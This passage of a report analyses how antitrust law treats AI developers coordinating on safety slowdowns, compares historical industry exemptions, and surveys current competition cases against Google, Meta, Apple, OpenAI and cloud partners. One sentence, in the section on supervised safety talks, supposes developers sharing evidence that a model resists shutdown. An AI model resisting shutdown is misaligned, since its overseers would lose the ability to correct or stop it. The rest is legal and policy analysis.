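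The companies' best defence is therefore likely to be that three executives praised a policy proposal without promising to do anything. Altman's full sentence supports this reading. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence", which could mean safety testing rather than a slower pace. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more because it describes actual cooperation, but they would have to show that the companies discussed pace. The remark does not mention SpaceXAI, so the case against that company looks weaker.

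The plaintiffs must also prove harm. They say that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. If a better model arrived two months late and a subscriber would have valued the improvement at $5 a month, the loss would be $10, or $30 after damages are tripled. For 10 million subscribers, the total would be $300 million. But it is hard to prove when the model would otherwise have arrived, especially in a lawsuit filed six days after the essay. To get an injunction, the plaintiffs would need to show only a threat of harm, which is easier.

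The companies could also argue that the rule of reason applies, and any company whose terms require arbitration could try to keep its customers out of a class action. None of the four immediately responded to Fortune's request for comment. Press reports from September describe the filing but no ruling. Even if the plaintiffs lose because there was no agreement, that ruling would not establish that such an agreement would be legal.

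### Asking the government for a slowdown

The companies have a stronger defence for anything they said to persuade the government. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after Supreme Court decisions of 1961 and 1965, competitors can lobby together for a law even if they want it to hurt their rivals. In the first case, railways had run a deceptive publicity campaign for laws that would restrict lorries, and the Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply. The doctrine does not protect shams, such as baseless lawsuits that a company files only to burden a competitor.

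OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore jointly ask Congress for a speed limit or for an antitrust exemption. The *Buist* plaintiffs accept this and say they object only to a private agreement. The doctrine would not protect the companies if they began following a shared limit while waiting for Congress to act. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, DC, stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that they could campaign for higher fees but that their boycott was illegal per se, even though its purpose was to change a law.

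In *Allied Tube*, the steel pipe makers argued that influencing the fire code was like lobbying because many state and local governments adopted it as law. The Court disagreed because a private association wrote the code and its members had their own economic interests. AI developers who agreed on a standard in an industry body likewise could not gain immunity just by hoping that regulators would copy it.

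### What European law would allow

A private slowdown could also break European law, even if all the companies involved were American. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, an article in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, examine 14 forms of cooperation between AI companies under Article 101 of the EU treaty. They note that the European Commission can fine violators up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

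In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that is close to building artificial general intelligence. The promise is lawful if OpenAI makes it alone. But if its rivals publish matching promises, the European Commission might treat the announcements as an agreement. In 2016 the Commission took the preliminary view that container shipping companies could break Article 101 by publicly announcing future price increases, even without direct contact. Companies can also break the law by making an agreement they never carry out, so showing that AI development did not slow down would not be a complete defence.

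European law distinguishes agreements whose object is to restrict competition from those that merely have that effect. Limits on output fall into the first group, and the Commission does not have to prove that they did harm. It applied this rule to technology in 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission also told the carmakers that some of their cooperation was acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

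Safety can count for more under EU competition law than under US antitrust law, at least in principle. Hua and Belfield think that safety improvements could qualify as benefits under the exemption in Article 101(3). But the companies would have to prove that the benefits outweigh the harm to customers and that no realistic alternative would restrict competition less. Some competition must also remain, which would be hard to show if every frontier developer joined the slowdown. Hua and Belfield therefore recommend that companies move researchers from product development to safety work instead of shutting down research, and that enough rivals stay outside the agreement. These limits would make a pause easier to defend in court, but the pause would slow AI development less.

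### Guidance or new law?

US agencies could remove some of the uncertainty themselves. They were still working on new collaboration guidelines in July 2026, five months after asking for comments, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before judging them.

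Restoring the old guidelines would not help much. One of their safety zones covered joint research only if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. Epoch AI counted five developers at the frontier of computing power. If only those five qualified, no more than two could work together within that zone. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants a new safe harbour for AI safety and security, but endorses Abbott's proposal to exclude plain agreements on output.

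Felstead proposes amending the 1993 research act to permit pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and follow a transparent, reviewable process. Felstead also supports an exemption for sharing information about AI risks and suggests that the Justice Department invite developers to request business review letters. Developers may hesitate to ask because the department can decline to state its intentions, which would leave them more worried than before. In the later article, Felstead says the cleanest solution would be a statute that orders developers to stop at set thresholds, but considers it unlikely in the near term.

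Most experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel of November 2026 preferred guidance to an exemption. One cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications", and another thought a standard-setting body could handle the problem under existing law. A third wanted regulation instead of cooperation, arguing that developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public. At least one accepted the case for an exemption or guidance to cover explicit coordination.

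The panel's preference makes most sense for sharing information about threats and testing models. Both are probably lawful already, and companies mainly need to know what information they can exchange. Just Security objects that the agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats left so much uncertainty that Congress had to pass an exemption the next year. But a customer would struggle to show harm from a shared list of hackers or a safety test, so a new law would be useful here but not essential.

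Guidance should also be enough for a release standard that an open body writes and each developer can choose whether to follow. If developers want to bind one another not to release a model that fails the standard, they would need a statute to be safe from lawsuits like *Buist*.

A shared limit on capability growth needs a new law, because guidance would not stop subscribers or states from suing. Congress could exempt some agreements, as the Banks–Schiff bill in the U.S. Senate would, or set a binding limit for every American developer.

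## What happened when other industries won antitrust exemptions?

Congress has relaxed antitrust law for several industries, and the results depended heavily on what it let companies do. The exemptions for telephone mergers, insurance and newspapers allowed companies to buy rivals or set prices together. Later laws on joint research and cyber threats allowed much less. The table also includes the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organise cooperation in emergencies.

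| Law | Who wanted it | Public reason | What it protects or protected | Who supervises | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willis-Graham Act, 1921 | AT&T, and smaller companies that wanted to sell | One telephone network is better than two | Mergers | Interstate Commerce Commission | The commission approved 271 of 274 deals by 1934 |
| McCarran-Ferguson Act, 1945 | Insurers and state officials | States should regulate insurance | Insurance business under state regulation, including joint rate-setting | State regulators | Most insurers still have the exemption |
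| Newspaper Preservation Act, 1970 | Publishers | Cities need more than one editorial voice | Joint prices and shared profits | Attorney General, for new agreements | Many of the weaker papers closed anyway |
| National Cooperative Research Act, 1984 | Technology companies and the Reagan administration | American companies must keep up with Japan | Joint research, through lighter penalties | Courts | Research ventures without joint pricing |
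| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, 2015 | Business groups | Companies need faster warnings of attacks | Exchanges of threat information | No regulator approves each exchange | The law lapsed in 2025 and Congress revived it |
| Defense Production Act, 1950 | Federal government | Emergencies require cooperation | Conduct under an approved agreement | The sponsoring agency, Justice Department and FTC | Oil supply agreements in the 1950s, medical supplies in 2020 |

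### AT&T and the case for one telephone company

AT&T's main patents expired in the mid-1890s, and thousands of independent telephone companies entered the market. The number of American telephones rose from 266,000 in 1894 to 6.1 million at the start of 1908, while the share belonging to AT&T's Bell System fell from 89 to 50 per cent. Purple Motes' *early U.S. telephone competition* (2010) calculates that Bell's revenue per telephone fell by about half after inflation, probably mostly because it cut prices.

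Competition also left hundreds of towns with two unconnected telephone systems. Customers of one could not call customers of the other, so a shop might need two telephones. AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, argued that rivals were wasting money on duplicate wires and that one regulated company should serve everyone, an early version of the natural monopoly argument. But connecting the systems would have let customers call one another without a single owner, and AT&T had refused to connect with its remaining rivals.

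To avoid an antitrust suit, AT&T promised in a 1913 letter, known as the Kingsbury Commitment, to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, to stop buying competing telephone companies if the federal regulator objected, and to connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* explains that these promises required little of the company. The connection applied only to exchanges more than fifty miles apart, added ten cents to each call, and did not let Bell's customers call the independents' customers.

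In 1917 the Justice Department loosened the limit on purchases, letting AT&T buy a competitor if it sold an equal number of telephones to independents elsewhere. AT&T sold about 182,000 telephones and bought 161,000 in 1918 and 1919, according to History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted*. The swaps stopped AT&T from growing through purchases, at least in those two years, but they also left more towns with only one telephone company.

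By 1921 many lawmakers agreed with Vail. A House committee saw no benefit in having telephone companies compete for the same town's customers, according to the Center for American Progress' *AT&T and whatever happened to antitrust*. Under the Willis-Graham Act, the Interstate Commerce Commission had to hold a public hearing on each merger and decide whether it would benefit customers and the public. If the commission approved a merger, it was exempt from any federal law that would have prohibited it. States kept their own powers over telephone companies.

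Under these safeguards, the commission rejected only three deals in 13 years. From 1921 to 1934, AT&T bought about 1.12 million telephones and sold 151,000. Bell's share of American telephones rose from 64 per cent in 1921 to 83 per cent in 1939.

The exemption did not cause all of that increase. Bell's share had already risen by 14 points before Congress acted, and its net purchases after 1921 equalled only about 7 per cent of the telephones then in use. Telephone prices kept falling relative to other prices for decades, so the monopoly did not stop technical progress, but nobody knows how much further they would have fallen with competition. The government sued to break up the Bell System in 1974, and the breakup did not take effect until 1984.

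The Mackinac Center, a free-market research group, notes that many now question the natural monopoly theory behind such policies. An AI developer making Vail's argument today would be asking officials to predict that competition could not last, and a merger would make that prediction hard to test.

### Insurance: sharing data and setting prices

Insurers sought an exemption after they lost in court. The Supreme Court had long treated insurance as a matter for the states, but in 1944 it ruled that federal law applied. The decision let prosecutors pursue nearly 200 insurers on criminal price-fixing charges, according to the ABA Journal's *Forces of Change*. GAO, the congressional auditor, recounts that state regulators and legislators joined the insurers in asking Congress to clarify the states' powers. Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act within a year.

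The McCarran-Ferguson Act suspended antitrust enforcement against insurers until 1948. After that, antitrust law would apply only where states did not regulate the business. The states passed laws to regulate it, so insurers kept most of their protection. *Courts Narrow McCarran-Ferguson Antitrust Exemption for "Business of Insurance"* (Rubin, 2007) explains that the exemption does not cover boycotts. In 1993, the Supreme Court applied that exception and let states pursue claims that insurers had used boycotts to force changes in standard liability policies.

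Insurers have a good argument for sharing some information. If each house has a 1 per cent chance of a fire in a year, an insurer with 100 customers expects one fire but could easily have none or three. Data on 100,000 houses would give it a much better estimate of the risk. IA Magazine's *Big 'I' Expresses Support for McCarran-Ferguson* argues that this is why pooled loss data helps small insurers compete. But insurers can share data on past losses without agreeing on what to charge. Courts have still held that the exemption covers cooperative ratemaking, according to the National Law Review's *Health and Dental Insurers' Federal Antitrust Exemption under McCarran-Ferguson Act Partially Repealed*.

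It is unclear how much the exemption raises prices. During a 2009 debate over repealing it for health and medical malpractice insurers, several consumer groups claimed that repeal would cut insurance costs by 20 per cent, according to an industry association quoted by PropertyCasualty360 (2009). The Congressional Budget Office predicted no significant effect on health premiums and expected any savings from stopping forbidden practices to be very small (*CBO finds no savings from altering antitrust exemption*, PropertyCasualty360, 2009). This estimate is weaker evidence about car and home insurance, where joint work on rates has been more important.

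Congress repealed most of the health insurers' exemption in January 2021 but still let them pool historical loss data. MMIT's *McCarran-Ferguson Repeal Is Unlikely to Change Status Quo* reports that experts expected little practical effect. If they were right, health insurers didn't need such a broad exemption to do their useful joint work, but they kept it for more than 75 years.

### Newspapers: joint profits and separate newsrooms

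The Newspaper Preservation Act also reversed a court defeat, a 1969 Supreme Court ruling that an agreement between Tucson's two daily newspapers broke antitrust law. In 1940 the papers had agreed to set subscription and advertising prices together and pool their profits, while keeping separate newsrooms. Their combined pre-tax profits rose from $27,531 that year to about $1.7 million in 1964. Some of the increase came from inflation and Tucson's rapid growth, but ending their commercial rivalry clearly benefited the owners.

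Publishers told Congress that without such agreements many cities would lose their second newspaper. The Justice Department's antitrust chief opposed an exemption, but the Nixon administration backed one after publishers lobbied the White House. The 1970 act protected 22 existing agreements. The Attorney General could approve a new one only after finding that one of the papers was in probable danger of financial failure.

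This test gave a newspaper a reason to keep losing money. Suppose a price war costs each of two papers $10 million a year, but a joint agreement would later earn each of them $20 million. Each might continue the war, hoping to defeat its rival or qualify for the exemption. In Detroit, an administrative law judge recommended against an agreement between the *Free Press* and the *News*, partly out of concern about this strategy. Attorney General Edwin Meese approved it anyway in 1988.

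Both Detroit papers were still publishing when their agreement ended in 2025. But the *Tucson Citizen* stopped printing in 2009, and its owner still kept a half share in the joint business with the surviving paper. Many other agreements also ended with the loss of one newspaper. Second newspapers were disappearing in cities without agreements too, so the exemption may have delayed some closures, but it did not require owners to spend their extra profits on journalism.

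An antitrust exemption for an AI slowdown would need a stronger condition. If developers cut research spending over safety concerns, the law could require them to show how much of the savings they had moved into safety work.

### Joint research without joint prices

By the 1980s American technology companies feared that Japanese rivals were overtaking them. In 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, the forerunner of the 1993 law on joint research ventures. Its supporters argued that the threat of lawsuits was slowing technological progress. Felstead compares that argument with today's case for AI safety cooperation. The agencies publish a general description of each venture that seeks the act's protection, so outsiders can learn who is taking part.

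SEMATECH, a consortium that 14 American chip makers formed in 1987, was the best-known venture of this kind. The federal government provided half of its annual budget of about $200 million. The members had planned to develop manufacturing methods together but were reluctant to share their best ones, so the consortium concentrated on improving the equipment they all bought from suppliers.

In a 1996 study, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared research spending by members of the SEMATECH consortium with that of other American chip makers. They estimated that SEMATECH reduced its members' spending by about $300 million a year, or 9 per cent. This suggested that the consortium mainly helped members avoid duplicating each other's research. One theory had predicted that it would lead them to do more research of the kind that benefits the whole industry.

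That saving would be good for society if the members learned as much as before for less money. But a cartel that agreed to compete less on research would also cut its spending, so lower spending alone doesn't show which happened. The benign explanation is more plausible for SEMATECH, because its members still had to compete with one another and with Japanese companies, and American chip makers regained the largest share of the world market in the early 1990s. Other causes, including a trade agreement with Japan, may also have helped them recover.

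SEMATECH could still disadvantage outsiders. Cypress Semiconductor, a smaller chip maker, complained that members got earlier access to new equipment. Project Glasswing raised the same concern for smaller browser makers and security firms. SEMATECH's federal subsidy ended in 1996, and the consortium continued with private money. The arrangement never depended on letting members fix chip prices or merge.

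### Sharing information about cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act is the closest precedent for AI developers that want to warn one another about attacks. It does not permit companies to fix prices, divide markets, organise boycotts, or exchange customer lists or information about future competitive plans. Two companies could therefore tell each other about a software flaw but not compare launch dates.

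Legal protection does not guarantee that companies will share much information. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that participation in the department's automated sharing programme fell by more than half between 2020 and 2022. Companies could still exchange information through private groups, so this finding does not cover all sharing, but the decline is a reason to doubt that antitrust law was the only obstacle.

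The act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November until 30 January 2026, then extended it to 30 September 2026. Exchanges made after that date will be protected only if Congress extends the act again, but those made while it was in force remain protected. An AI exemption that expired by accident during a budget dispute could similarly stop developers from warning one another just when they needed to.

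### Emergency agreements and national security

The Defense Production Act requires closer supervision. Before companies can act under a voluntary agreement, the Attorney General must consult the FTC and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. A government official chairs the meetings at which companies draft the agreement, and a verbatim transcript is made. The Justice Department and FTC monitor how the companies carry out the agreement, which expires within five years unless the government renews it.

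Participants have a legal defence if they are sued, but only if they followed the agreement and did not act to evade antitrust law. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in August 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government has used such agreements mainly to increase or direct supplies. A plan to delay AI models would be an unusual use of the act. Sharing defences against an AI-enabled cyberattack would fit more easily.

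Congress added many of these safeguards in 1975, after earlier agreements had shown the need for them. When Britain boycotted Iranian oil in 1951, President Truman hesitated to let the major oil companies coordinate supplies for Europe because a cartel case against them was pending. He then allowed it over objections from the Justice Department and the FTC (O'Keefe 2020, *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?*).

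In 1956 the acting Attorney General concluded that a later oil agreement did more harm to competition than good for national defence, but the defence mobilisation office pressed him to keep it. Officials and the companies then secretly agreed that new antitrust safeguards would apply only to gathering information and would have no effect in an emergency. An outsider who read the safeguards would have thought the companies were supervised much more strictly than they were.

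O'Keefe, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote the study, examined eleven American episodes in which national security affected antitrust decisions. In seven of them, security and competition favored different outcomes. Security generally prevailed in all four that he dates before 1974, but in only one of the three later ones. In the AT&T case, for example, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to keep the telephone network together, but President Reagan sided with the Justice Department.

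O'Keefe links the change partly to the growing influence of economists who thought antitrust law should focus on consumers. Seven cases are too few to establish a trend, and he notes that the change could reverse if international rivalry becomes intense again. There are already signs that it could. In 2019 the Justice Department opposed the FTC's attempt to enforce an order against the chip company Qualcomm, arguing that the order would weaken America against China in mobile networks. An appeals court cited the security concerns when it put most of the order on hold, though it later ruled for Qualcomm on ordinary antitrust grounds.

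The president took part in five of the seven conflicts. An AI company with a national security argument may therefore gain more by persuading the White House than by persuading antitrust officials. The US government's approach during the Second World War was a safer way to accommodate security. Roosevelt postponed about 25 antitrust matters so that companies could concentrate on war production, but the government also paused the deadlines for bringing cases so that prosecutors could return to the postponed matters after the war.

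### Rules for an AI exemption

The safest precedents limit what companies may do, as well as the purpose they may do it for. "AI safety" could justify almost any agreement, much as "the public interest" justified nearly every telephone merger. A better exemption would name an activity, such as sharing the results of tests that check whether a model can help with biological weapons. It would also forbid developers from discussing customers, prices or unrelated products when they meet. The Banks–Schiff bill names the risks it covers, but leaves companies more freedom to choose how they respond than such an exemption would.

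Government officials should attend the meetings, including some responsible for protecting competition, because a specialist regulator may come to see its industry's largest companies as partners. A Justice Department lawyer could object before a discussion of safety turned into one about market share. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, warns in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies want immunity from collusion law, their own regulator and limits on state laws all at once. AT&T did well under a similar combination, although states kept their powers over telephone companies.

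The public should know who is cooperating, for what purpose and under what restrictions. Companies can keep dangerous technical details secret without hiding the agreement. In August 2026 the White House discussed a framework for reviewing frontier models with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but had no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers feared the rules would favour large companies with closed models, which they could have checked if the rules had been published.

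An expiry date forces companies to justify their protection again, but the history of the cybersecurity act shows the danger that useful work will stop if the protection lapses. Congress could reduce that danger by copying the Defense Production Act, which has a permanent procedure for approving agreements that each expire. Approval might last five years for information sharing but only 90 days for an agreement to delay a particular model, with a new review before any extension.

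Mergers are hard to undo after an exemption expires, so an AI safety exemption should not cover them. It should not cover price agreements either, because developers do not need them to test models or delay a dangerous one.

These rules rest on a few very different cases. The narrower laws may look better partly because they covered activities where companies had less to gain from colluding. A pacing agreement would be harder to supervise than SEMATECH because restricting competition would be its whole purpose rather than a side effect.

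### Safety talks without an exemption

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". They propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Supervised talks without an exemption would easily meet two of the historical tests, because companies would get no new protection for prices or mergers, and customers could still sue if the discussions became a cartel.

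The talks' rules would determine how well they met the other tests. The talks might usefully cover one dangerous capability at a time, with competition officials present and a public record of the participants and their conclusions. They should also have a fixed end date, because "until better leadership arrives" could mean two years or twenty. If the current government cannot be trusted to write a good exemption, it may also be an unreliable supervisor. State attorneys general or independent observers could help, though neither could promise the companies immunity from federal law.

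Supervision alone would not make an agreement lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their programme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it.

AI developers could therefore use supervised talks to compare evidence that a model resists shutdown, but they would need a new law before they could agree to delay the model's release without risking antitrust liability.

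## How are courts and competition authorities treating AI firms now?

Antitrust law restricts more than cooperation between AI companies on safety. Regulators, rivals and customers have challenged companies for paying to be the default, closing a messaging app to competing assistants, and tying a developer to one cloud provider. Authorities have also asked whether investing in a developer, or hiring most of its staff, counts as a merger. An exemption for safety talks would cover none of this conduct, so a leading firm that wanted more freedom to engage in it would need weaker enforcement of the ordinary rules.

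### Google's search monopoly and its AI rivals

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had broken section 2 of the Sherman Act by illegally maintaining a monopoly in search. Google had paid phone makers, mobile carriers and browser companies to make it the exclusive default, through contracts that covered about half of all US searches. In his opinion on remedies, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), Mehta wrote that rivals could not collect enough queries to compete effectively. Google's share rose from 80 per cent in 2009 to 89 per cent in 2020.

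The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. No witness at the first trial called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 hearing on remedies did. Apple's Eddy Cue also testified at the hearing that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots.

Google objected that chatbots were outside the markets it had monopolized. The judge applied a test from the remedies in the Microsoft case of the early 2000s, based on whether a newer technology could work similarly to the excluded products and had a reasonable chance of weakening the monopoly. He found that chatbots met the test because, like search engines, they can answer questions on a wide range of subjects. He also wanted to stop Google from using its dominance in search to win the market for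 AI assistants.

The remedies therefore cover AI products as well as search:

- Google cannot sign exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, or make a phone maker install one of them to get its app store.
- It cannot make its payments depend on a partner keeping one of these products in place for more than a year.
- It must give qualified competitors some of its search index and user data, and sell them search results while they build their own technology.

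The data could help AI developers because many chatbots look up web pages before they answer, a step called grounding. OpenAI was having quality problems with an outside supplier's search results when it asked Google for a partnership, and Google declined. Such problems also led OpenAI to build its own index.

Google and the government disagreed about which AI products and companies the judgment should cover. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's December opinion in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025) limits the AI products covered to those for which answering questions on many subjects is a principal function. This leaves out AI features in Gmail and Google Photos. A company that wants Google's data must pass security audits, pose no risk to national security and show each year that it still plans to compete in or with search. The judge named OpenAI as a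 company that should have no trouble qualifying, so the leading chatbot company can get Google's data to help it compete in search.

The same AI rivals also persuaded the judge to be lenient. They had raised so much money that he considered them better placed to compete with Google than almost any search company had been in decades. The government wanted to ban Google from paying for default placement, and its economist predicted that a ban could move 31 per cent of searches to competitors. The judge found that figure too speculative. He thought many partners would keep Google as the default anyway, so a ban would save Google money. It had paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022. Partners that switched would probably earn less, and Mozilla feared that its Firefox browser might not survive. He let the payments continue, but said he would reconsider if competition did not recover.

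He also refused to make Google sell Chrome. Under the precedent he followed, a break-up requires clearer evidence that illegal conduct created or preserved the monopoly. He found that Google's quality and investment had played an important part in its dominance. More than 80 per cent of Chrome's users live outside the United States, the only country the case covered.

Sharma (2025), in *US Court's Remedies Not Enough Given Google Can Continue to Pay*, argues that the remedies will not open the market because Google can still buy the default position for both search and AI. Suppose Google earns $10 a year from each user of a default and a rival earns $6. Google can win by paying just over $6 per user per year, whatever the contract's length. Annual contracts let a better rival bid sooner, but they do not help it earn enough to win. Access to Google's data might help it earn more, though the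 judge accepted that an established search engine such as Bing might gain little. He cited Allcott and colleagues' estimate that Google's data would shift Bing's market share by only about one percentage point, but noted that they had studied only desktop computers, where Bing is strongest.

Both sides have appealed in the Google search case. In July 2026 enforcers asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states say that Google otherwise remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly ruling, arguing that it competed on the merits (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly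 Verdict*, 2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They are still arguing in the trial court over how to carry out the remedies.

In September 2026 a judge in Virginia declined to break up Google's advertising technology business, although she had found illegal monopolies in it. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges have now found that Google broke the law and let it keep the means it used to do so. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that US agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials against Amazon and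 Apple still to come. A leading AI firm therefore has more reason to fear limits on its contracts, or an order to share data, than a break-up.

### Meta's WhatsApp rules

In October 2025, Meta announced terms that would bar general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's business service starting in January 2026. Companies could still use AI to answer their own customers, but people could no longer chat with ChatGPT inside WhatsApp, while Meta's own assistant would remain available.

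Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while the case continued, and Meta then exempted Italian phone numbers from the ban. The European Commission opened its own case that month, which at first covered the European Economic Area except Italy. Both cases rest on Article 102 of the EU treaty, on the theory that Meta is using a dominant position in messaging to keep rivals out of a second market, AI assistants.

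Meta offered to let rival AI chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee, but on 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered it to restore free access. Meta had five working days to comply, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). If, for example, a rival assistant sent someone 200 replies a month and Meta charged 5 cents for each, the rival would owe Meta $10 a month for a user who may pay it nothing.

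Meta said it would appeal. It objects that the Commission is letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. That complaint about price is reasonable, but it does not explain the original ban. The Commission rejected Meta's other arguments, that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that the load on its systems justified keeping them out, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its annual revenue if it does not comply. The Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

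An American court might rule differently on the same facts, because under *Trinko* companies have almost no duty to help their rivals. A plaintiff would rely on *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985), in which the owner of three ski mountains stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger owner, partly because it had given up a profitable arrangement to hurt a competitor. Meta also withdrew access it had previously allowed. But in *Trinko* the Court placed *Aspen* at or near the outer limit of section 2, so the case would be difficult to win.

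The EU could also use its Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. The act lists virtual assistants among the services it can regulate, but the Commission had not designated any by mid-September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*).

### xAI's suit against Apple and OpenAI

Apple began building ChatGPT into its devices in December 2024, so that Siri, its voice assistant, could pass some questions to it. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI and X Corp sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas. The plaintiffs accused the two companies of conspiring to monopolize the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). They said the deal gave OpenAI exclusive access to a huge number of questions from iPhone users,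 and that Apple's App Store favoured ChatGPT over xAI's chatbot, Grok.

The first claim resembles the case against Google, since both concern an exclusive deal that deprives rivals of users and data. But courts usually require an exclusive contract to close off a large part of the market, often 40 or 50 per cent, before they find it unlawful. Suppose half of all chatbot users have iPhones and send a tenth of their questions through Siri. The contract would then cover only 5 per cent of questions, and iPhone users could still download Grok. xAI could answer that Siri will become far more important as assistants begin to carry out tasks, but it would need evidence for that prediction.

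The judge let the case go ahead in the autumn of 2025. On 14 September 2026 the Musk companies said they had resolved their claims against Apple (Claims Journal, *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple*, 2026), but they did not disclose the terms. OpenAI asked to see the agreement, but the court found it irrelevant to the remaining dispute (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). The claims against OpenAI continue, so the court has yet to decide whether an exclusive deal to supply a phone's AI assistant is illegal.

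### Partnerships between cloud companies and developers

In January 2025 FTC staff published a report on three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received shares or a cut of revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to limit the developer's dealings with others. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud. If a cloud company invests $5 billion and the developer must spend $4 billion of it on that company's servers, most of the investment comes back as sales.

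FTC staff said that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers might leave other developers short of computing power and engineers, make it expensive for the partnered developers to change clouds, and give the cloud companies confidential information about a competitor's technology. A cloud company that sells its own models could, for example, notice a surge in its partner's computing use and guess that a new model was coming. But the partnerships also funded developers that now compete with their investors. The staff's report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chairman days later, dissented from part of it.

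Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether several of these deals were mergers. It can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another, which is less than control. It can also review a later move from influence to control.

| Deal | CMA's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025, not a reviewable merger | Microsoft had influence from 2019 but had not gained control since |
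| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024, not a reviewable merger | Anthropic's British business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024, not a reviewable merger | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024, a merger, but cleared | Inflection was a weak competitor |

The CMA began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, after OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman and Microsoft had helped to bring him back. Nearly 15 months later, it decided that merger law did not apply because Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI. It stressed that it had not found the partnership harmless. By then OpenAI depended less on Microsoft, which had given up its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity. Two months before the decision, the British government had replaced the CMA's chairman with a former Amazon executive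 as part of a push for economic growth. The timing invites suspicion, but the finding about control is plausible, since OpenAI was by then looking for other suppliers.

In a class action in California, ChatGPT subscribers accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. They argued that this left OpenAI short of computing power, which kept ChatGPT's price high and its quality low. In September 2026 the judge dismissed the antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

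Suits like this face an obstacle because federal antitrust law usually gives damages only to a company's direct customers, and the subscribers bought from OpenAI, not Microsoft. OpenAI could complain about the contract, but it had signed it and needed Microsoft's money. A cloud company can therefore worry less about lawsuits from a partner's customers than about a government investigation.

### Hiring the staff instead of buying the company

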